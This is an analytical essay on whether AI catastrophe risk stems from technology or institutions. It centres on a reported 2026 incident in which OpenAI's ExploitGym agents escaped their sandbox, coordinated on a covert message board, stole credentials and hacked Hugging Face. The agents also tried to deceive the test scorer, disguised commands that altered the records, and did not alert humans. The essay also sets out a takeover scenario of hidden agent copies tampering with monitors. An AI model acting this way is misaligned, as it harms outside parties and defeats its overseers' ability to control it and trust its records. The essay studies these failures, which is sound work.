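# Human judgement and institutions in the AI risk debate: the rival positions

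## What the disagreement is about and who takes which side

Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Those who take this danger seriously disagree about how much of it depends on people. Some think the danger comes mainly from the technology, because very capable AI is hard to direct and careful staff or good laws would help only slightly. Others think that companies, courts and governments will determine the outcome. A third group expects competition to push humans out of decisions even if every machine does what its owner wants, and a fourth expects AI to remain an ordinary technology that existing institutions can manage. The answer affects where research money should go and what to ask of governments.

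In this debate, human factors are the ways people's judgement, attention, incentives and habits affect whether a system runs safely. Institutions are companies, governments, courts and markets, and the rules and norms they work by. Both can be hard to separate from the machine, as a fatal car crash shows.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing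 the unit.

So the crash has a technical explanation and an organisational one, and they call for different fixes. Better vision software would have done nothing about the pressure on the engineers. But the technical explanation still matters, because a car that could reliably tell a pedestrian from a harmless object would have given the engineers much less reason to disable the brake. The same split reappeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, safety researchers largely saw a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners largely saw a careless company.

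### Accidents, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on AI governance at Oxford, used the Uber case to criticise the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm done by people who use a working AI system for bad ends, such as faking a voice to defraud someone. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one bad actor, one careless engineer or one faulty machine.

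Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from incentives and relations among many actors rather than from a single faulty machine or bad actor. Their example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the First World War's origins, this pushed governments that were mostly acting defensively into a far larger war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, they helped cause a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

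A risk has structural causes if one person or firm behaving differently would not reduce it much, because someone else would soon do what that person or firm did not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

The Uber crash passes that test less clearly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies. Waymo built a strong safety culture and became the market leader. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was set to close, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause the commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample,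 but their records show that competition left firms room to choose differently, and that markets and regulators punished bad choices, in Uber's case after a death.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written in collaboration with Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a third category beside them. The Uber engineers, for example, made a mistake and also had an incentive to make it. Since one can examine any risk for structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". It is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

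David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, makes a more basic complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably final disaster.) Krueger holds that most existential risk from AI is structural, as it is with climate change. On this view, calling such a disaster an accident excuses developers who had every reason to foresee it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects that people who are somewhat selfish will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger regards this as negligence, and as the default for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it.

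Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, while "structural" is the word that sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, added the example of Three Mile Island, where a presidential commission with "accident" in its name still assigned plenty of blame for the reactor's partial meltdown.

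Shah and Byrnes seem to be right about what "accident" means, at least for products and industrial plants. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point but kept a worry that does not depend on the definition. People who hear "accident" may conclude that developers simply need to take more care, and overlook the incentives that push developers to take less. Blaming Boeing, for example, does not by itself change the incentives of other manufacturers.

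Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, did not think it would help to say "recklessness" instead. Engineers would notice no reckless feelings in themselves and decide that the warning was meant for someone else. Worse, in his view, the discussion would drift towards psychology and away from "properties of the AI itself". A commenter on the *Clarifications* post suggested borrowing the law's range of terms between intent and accident: a side effect one knows will happen, a risk one knows about (recklessness), and a risk one should have known about (negligence). These terms fit the Uber case better than either category does, because the engineers did not intend a death but switched off a safety device on purpose.

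### What people mean by alignment and by control

Alignment, in the sense most relevant to this dispute, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system that does not pursue those goals is misaligned. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The agent completed its task, but in a way that few users would have approved.

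Researchers use "alignment" in different senses, and some apparent disagreements about it are partly disagreements about which sense is meant. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it competently does what people ask of it. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its use in the real world creates or worsens harmful social trends, even when it works as designed. Under "takeover avoidance", the concern is a future system that optimises for outcomes people do not want and resists correction. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers with this last concern, and spread from there.

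These aims can conflict. A recommender system that maximises clicks may satisfy its developer while polarising its audience. Getting a language model to make things up less often improves its reliability and probably benefits society, but someone worried about takeover may object that a more accurate model that is better informed about its own situation is also better able to deceive its overseers. A person who says that "alignment is not enough" may be making a modest claim about task reliability or a much bolder one about takeover, and the two claims need different replies.

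"Loss of control" is similarly ambiguous. It usually means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they fail to prevent or stop. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed existing uses of the term and found that most concern control over the AI. They propose a definition based on people instead, in which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the supply of something they need. This can happen with systems far below superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). The broader definition therefore covers a society that slowly stops getting what it wants, as well as a rogue AI.

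### Four questions that get run together

Much of the argument between the camps becomes easier to follow once one separates these questions:

1. What would cause a catastrophe?
2. Is solving alignment necessary to avoid one, sufficient, or neither?
3. Where would extra effort help most?
4. Will today's institutions still matter once AI exceeds human ability?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger comes from the technology rather than from institutions, but they propose a political remedy, an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

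Whether alignment is necessary is also a separate question from whether it is sufficient. In the exchange with Byrnes, Krueger argued that humanity could decline to build very capable AI, and that a rule never to build it would be easier to coordinate around than a rule to wait until it is safe. Byrnes answered that people might delay it for a while but probably could not put it off forever. Byrnes also said that alignment is obviously not enough, but that this is no reason to think it unnecessary. If humanity is eventually going to build such AI, it will need to know how to do so safely, however good its laws are.

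The question about extra effort is what it would add. Even indispensable work can be a poor use of the next dollar if it is already well funded or progress is very slow. Kapoor and Narayanan address this question when they say that further investment in controlling AI agents is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment. Someone could accept their claim and still believe that unsolved alignment will eventually be fatal.

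Views on the role of institutions after AI exceeds human ability depend largely on whether one thinks a superintelligence could ignore those institutions. Courts and regulators work because the people and firms they govern can be fined, sued or shut down. The camps disagree sharply about whether that would hold for an AI that can outplan its regulators.

### The four views

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known proponents of the technical-difficulty view, which is that the danger comes mainly from how hard it is to align very capable AI. The argument requires only modest assumptions about society. On this view, even wise companies might fail, though foolish ones increase the danger.

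People who hold the institutions-first view think that the outcome depends mainly on companies, states and laws, and that improving these therefore matters more than further alignment research. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper is the main advocate considered here.

On the structural view, competition and dependence can remove human influence even if each AI system does what its owner wants. Krueger, Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit hold this view. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that incentives within the economy, culture and the state could move each of them away from human preferences, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues).

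Narayanan and Kapoor are the main proponents of the normal-technology view that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, and that people and institutions will continue to shape and control its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their argument that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points between a new capability and its effects on society where people can intervene.

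| View | Main cause of a catastrophe | Is alignment necessary or sufficient? | Where extra effort helps most | Do institutions matter after AI exceeds human ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical-difficulty | Very capable AI with goals nobody intended | Necessary if anyone builds such AI; nearly sufficient for some holders | Alignment research, or a halt until it succeeds | Very little, if the AI is misaligned |
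| Institutions-first | Poorly governed companies and states | Useful, not sufficient | Laws, oversight and company practice | Yes |
| Structural | Competition and growing dependence on AI | Not sufficient | Coordination and changed incentives | They may persist but stop serving people |
| Normal-technology | Careless or harmful use by people and organisations | Useful, not sufficient, and not the main defence | Control of AI systems, and society's resilience | Yes, for as far ahead as one can usefully predict |

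The table simplifies some positions. For example, "nearly sufficient" fits Bensinger, who thinks solving alignment would still leave a small but real risk of global totalitarianism and a larger risk that developers who are too sure of their own values would do lasting damage.

The technical-difficulty and normal-technology views are the most sharply opposed, and Narayanan and Kapoor identify where they disagree. They accept that AI capabilities keep growing. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may then escape control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can withhold the power through limited access, monitoring and the ordinary requirement that a system prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts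 it with major ones. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so part of their answer to the question about institutions is that the imagined situation will not arise. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a related position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), denying that human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

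Many people do not fit any single row. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) made this point about an earlier dispute between those most concerned with AI's present social harms and those most concerned with uncontrollable future systems. Opinions on extinction, the pace of progress and companies' motives tend to cluster, but many people hold combinations that match neither stereotype. The positions themselves also overlap. As Krueger noted, even Yudkowsky's stories of doom feature companies racing one another and teams talking themselves into cutting corners.

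The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, takes a mixed position. He accepts the normal-technology account of jobs and growth but rejects its account of safety, and thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), disagree with him about the restrictions, but they concede that their economic and safety arguments are different. Their economic forecast relies on organisations being slow to adopt new tools, and an attacker does not have to wait for them to do so.

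## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a person approving each step. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described the incident in a technical report as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. It bears on the dispute over human factors because the agents ignored limits that they had described correctly in their own reasoning, and because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

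The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To find out the most a model could do, staff switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. They relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public in a more restricted form. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release.

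### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

The first signs appeared during training in May. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents tasks that were impossible because they depended on files the agents could not reach. On May 12 one of these agents left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, asking for its missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26 some of them had also found a way through the server to the internet. Around that date a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and also noticed forbidden internet access. The messaging continued, and in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

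On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its report. One guess is that the staff took signs of hacking for normal test activity, since ExploitGym is a hacking test.

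The agents' traffic grew so heavy that the server failed late on July 4. While investigating the outage on July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running within hours. They also blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI then launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

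The new restrictions lasted only hours. The earliest runs in METR's records began at about 9 p.m. UTC on July 7, and according to OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. Later that day they had a new message board. On July 10 an agent found login credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, collected more credentials and copied private source code.

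The damage could have been worse. According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed had achieved nothing.

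OpenAI did not detect the attack as it happened. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to the source of the attack came on July 19 and concerned its own systems, where agents had gained control of part of the research infrastructure. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, shared information with Hugging Face and concluded that the attack had probably come from OpenAI's own test. They blocked ExploitGym that day. OpenAI told the public on July 21 and stopped all use of the research model on July 25.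 The Decoder, a technology news site, estimated that OpenAI took a week or more after the first problematic behaviour to realise what had happened, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Counted from the observation in late May, the delay was about eight weeks.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents write out before they act.

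About 1,200 agents had used that board during the period under study, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how their test was scored, although early reports said they were stealing the answers. METR found that within hours they had worked out how the test, ExploitGym, generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. They held back from using the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, but they spent days trying to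 deceive the scorer they imagined. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it marked 97 as interested in the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check those labels carefully.

The agents also divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task, so some agents recruited volunteers that had little computing budget left or had already "poisoned" their own transcripts by seeing a flag. One agent persuaded itself to take part on the grounds that the information had "high value to many". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

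Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another considered this and concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical reservations rarely changed what agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering.

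A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none of these agents did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to report, although they did not look for one. Some raised their concern on the message board instead.

About 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The ones METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents stated that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and very few wrote anything about deceiving people. But the technique also altered the records that the human investigators were reading.

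OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the events of May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it.

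The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to do most of the reading. Its descriptions tended to take the agents' viewpoint. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR also admits that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

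Independent researchers have examined what the agents did, but almost all the evidence about what staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI. In its report, OpenAI openly describes several missed signals, but it focuses on technical lessons and defers its review of how staff responded.

### The case for blaming the agents

On the alignment reading, the central fact is that capable agents understood what their operators wanted and did something else. Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), classes the episode among "misalignment incidents". OpenAI agrees and attributes the behaviour to training.

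The research model was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. That includes behaviour that earns the reward in an unintended way, which researchers call reward hacking. In one example from OpenAI, an agent was told to publish a post showing a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time there and received its reward. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run behind the research model and found that, as training went on, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common and data sharing between agents that should not have been in contact rose sharply.

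Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote a week after the disclosure that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the world's best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one. If she is right, more careful staff would not have produced a model that stayed within bounds.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal account. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and gone looking for answers, and was surprised by the scale of the cooperation, the agents' readiness to sacrifice their own tasks, and the effort they put into altering records. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra judged that the incident was more than half of the way from there to an AI takeover.

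Cotra envisions a takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden group of running copies, tamper with the systems meant to find them, and bring newer models into the group. Cotra thinks leading models will probably be able to set up such a group within about six months. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later systems, on which governments and armies might by then depend. Cotra concedes that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but argues that later ones could easily hide if that became their aim. For that reason Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot (a serious but survivable incident that could prompt people to act before a worse one) and possibly the last clear one. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning shot so far.

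Cotra's "more than half" is a personal judgement about a distance that nobody can measure, and it rests on one large jump between publicly known cases. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and nothing in METR's findings shows them trying to outlast the test or to gain power for its own sake. The findings support a narrower but still serious conclusion, that hundreds of copies of a model, given an obstacle and a way to communicate, organised themselves within days around a goal their operators had ruled out, and none of them told a person.

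### The case for blaming the company

Recorded Future accepts that the agents' ability to carry out a long attack unaided was new, but is more concerned that OpenAI failed to prepare for it. It argues that OpenAI may have needed to switch off the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but should then have compensated with stricter network isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing resources, live monitoring and automatic shutdown whenever an agent crossed a boundary. In its view, an organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the actions the agent chooses.

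Several AI safety researchers agreed that containment was a problem. Stephen Casper told Scientific American that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it. Kapoor and Narayanan prioritized better control of agents over further alignment research.

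Others object to the language of the debate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words like "rogue" distract from how a company designed the test and what its managers decided. The inquiries that US authorities have since opened could then end up building OpenAI's defence for it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. Some people online called the incident a marketing stunt. Platformer, a technology newsletter, dismissed that claim as ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked a partner, and the company had failed to notice for days.

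Nguyen and colleagues have a point about how "rogue" sounds, since people rarely blame an employer for a rogue employee the way they blame it for a bad policy. But evidence of misalignment does not have to help the company. If developers had long expected this kind of behaviour, as Toner reports, OpenAI had more reason to contain it and cannot use it as an excuse for weak containment.

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticises the AI industry's habit of explaining whatever a model does by its intentions. The caution is fair, because the transcripts contain text that a model generated, and nobody knows how closely such text reflects the process that produced the actions. But the main finding, that agents repeatedly generated text saying an action was off limits and then took it, does not depend on claims about intentions.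 Operators need to know about this behaviour whatever its internal cause.

Unlike the organisational reading, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) blames the limits of the models. Archer argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when events had made its instructions absurd, and would question them. In Archer's view, language models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the context has started and cannot see that it has stopped making sense. Archer therefore attributes what looks like rebellion to a lack of general intelligence.

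Archer's diagnosis describes part of the incident well. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to beat an imaginary scorer on tasks that many of them had correctly identified as impossible. It fits less easily with the fact that some agents asked whether the attack was ethical. One of them withdrew, but more often, agents raised the question and carried on. The diagnosis also offers little comfort to someone worried about alignment, because a system that can break into a company but cannot question a pointless goal is close to what they have always feared, whether or not anyone calls it rogue.

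### Would better decisions have prevented the breach?

People could almost certainly have prevented this particular breach. Saxe, another expert whom Scientific American interviewed, suggested that OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment from the outside world, though he did not know the details of its setup. Agents on machines with no outside connection could not have reached Hugging Face. Even without that isolation, someone could have closed the message board in May, stopped the run on June 27, or kept the tests suspended after July 5.

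These choices were harder than they look in hindsight. The team that saw the messages in May did not know what would follow, and by June 27 the agents had not attacked any other company's production systems. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents in a hacking test had seized control of an internal server. They treated the episode as a software fault, and their fixes changed only that server and the agents' access to it. Nobody with the authority to delay the restart appears to have asked why the agents had behaved that way or whether they would do it again.

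OpenAI's estimate supports the organisational reading. The company says its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI tuned that system after the event, so it should catch this one. An alert's usefulness also depends on how people respond, and on June 27 people investigated an alert and let the run continue.

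Better decisions would have done less about the tendency behind the breach. The agents that built the first message board were doing ordinary training tasks, including one involving a spreadsheet and another involving a protein database. On May 26, six weeks before the July attack, agents in separate research used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. Suspending ExploitGym would have protected Hugging Face in July but left OpenAI with a model that behaved like this whenever a task was blocked. Salvaggio notes that reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta followed within weeks. These reports fit either reading, since the companies train their models in similar ways and compete under similar pressures.

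### Would better-aligned agents have made the lapses harmless?

In this case, if every agent given an impossible task had reported that it was impossible, the shared server and the missed alert would have been weaknesses that nobody exploited. Some agents did refuse or veto something, which shows that the models were capable of such restraint.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test using the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models run with. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could have had much of this large improvement in July by choosing different settings. But it was running tens of thousands of agents, and simply dividing the 700 attackers by 100 still leaves seven. The real number might be lower, since many agents joined only because others had. Even a few attackers might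 have been enough, though, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and a single agent started the main board. When agents can share what they find, a low average rate of misbehaviour protects the operator less than it would if each agent worked alone.

That reliability also depends on people. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of the three was especially rare. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent. The agents had been exchanging messages since May.

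The breach therefore required both agents that would break in if they could and an organisation that left them able to. Removing either cause would have prevented it, so, as with Uber's disabled brake, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to each.

The causes also reinforced each other. Part of the research model's training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. According to OpenAI, agents learned in training to improvise communication channels, training reinforced the habit, and this probably made agents more likely to think of a message board in July. A lapse in supervision in May may therefore have helped produce a less aligned model. The agents' behavior also affected supervision. By July 19 they had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the tool that monitored the company's security.

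Someone who stresses institutions can point out that the remedies for July were ordinary ones, such as isolating the network and stopping a suspicious run. Someone who stresses alignment will reply that these remedies work only while people can contain the agents and trust what the monitors show them. The July agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and learned to falsify some of their own records. Complete isolation would withstand more of this than monitoring would, but it would make the agents less useful, because their usefulness comes largely from the tools and information they can reach. OpenAI had connected the sandbox to the package server because some tests needed software from it.

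### Was it a normal accident?

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent disasters in complicated technical systems. The pessimistic side begins with Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. He called it tightly coupled if events follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to intervene. He argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare. On this view, an extra safety device can make matters worse, because it is one more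 part that can interact with the others.

OpenAI's package server illustrates this point well. Engineers had installed it partly as a safety measure, so that agents could get software without contacting public sites, but it became the agents' meeting place and their main way out. The events of July 8 to July 13 also look tightly coupled. Once one agent had shown that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours, much faster than OpenAI's staff were reviewing the agents' actions.

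The weeks before that do not fit the theory. A test is easy to interrupt. Stopping ExploitGym on June 27 would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, whereas operators cannot walk away from an overheating reactor. Between late May and July 7, OpenAI had a great deal of slack and did not use it. Perrow did not count every disaster as a normal accident. He blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 on managers who launched it despite warnings, and the restart on July 7 resembles that decision more than Three Mile Island.

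The incident also differs from the accidents Perrow's theory describes, in a way that makes the outlook worse. The valves and gauges of a power station fail together by chance, whereas the agents searched for combinations of weaknesses by trying thousands of actions and keeping the ones that worked. Such a search means that a chain of unlikely failures is no longer very unlikely. OpenAI draws a similar lesson in its report and promises several independent layers of defence. Perrow's theory is a reason to check whether those layers really are independent, since the agents got out through the last component that was supposed to be protective.

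Perrow's remedy for the most dangerous systems was to give them up where alternatives existed. Here, that would mean no longer running hacking tests on unrestricted models that have any connection to the outside. Developers could still use hacking tests to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it to the public.

### What a high-reliability organisation would have done

A more hopeful view comes from researchers who studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, the most junior sailor may halt flight operations if they see something wrong. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such findings into five habits of high-reliability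 organisations. These organisations treat small anomalies as symptoms of something larger, resist the first convenient explanation, keep their leaders informed about front-line work, practise recovering from failures, and let the people with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, whatever their rank.

Most of these habits were missing at some point in the timeline. In May a team noticed forbidden messages, the sort of small anomaly that such an organisation would pursue. On June 27 responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and seem to have worried less as a result. When leaders dealt with the damaged server in July, they didn't know a fact that colleagues had known for six weeks. On July 5 staff took the server offline within hours of discovering the problem, but they returned to normal so quickly that they learned little from the failure.

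Several of OpenAI's promised reforms follow the same principles. If its monitors report a severe problem, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also involving alignment researchers in incident response and deciding in advance who may halt an experiment. These are plans, and the pressure to resume testing will be just as strong next time.

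The model may apply only partly to AI companies. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying close calls with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's better. He found that secrecy and the wish to protect reputations had kept even a very disciplined organisation from learning what it should have. An AI company that guards its research from competitors faces the same temptation. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which many companies would not have done, but it did not let them examine the conduct of its own staff.

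High-reliability organisations, such as an aircraft carrier's crew, also learn by repeating similar operations thousands of times with equipment they know well. OpenAI's staff, however, receive a new kind of model every few months, with tendencies that nobody has yet discovered. On July 19, agents running on yet another internal model came across signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

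## AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the view that people and institutions will go on controlling AI and its effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, expect those effects to be very large. They use the title phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat the technology. They mean the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They had expected AI companies to take better precautions than OpenAI took in July 2026.

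### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that discussions of AI progress often merge. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or business's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slower process in which use spreads and organisations change how they work. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool on a large scale.

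Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. In World Bank conference slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), products with studies of whether they help their users, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic statistics. People go wrong when they use evidence about one stage to draw conclusions about another. A bar exam result, for example, is informative about a language model but much less so about legal practice, since lawyers' daily work differs from the exam.

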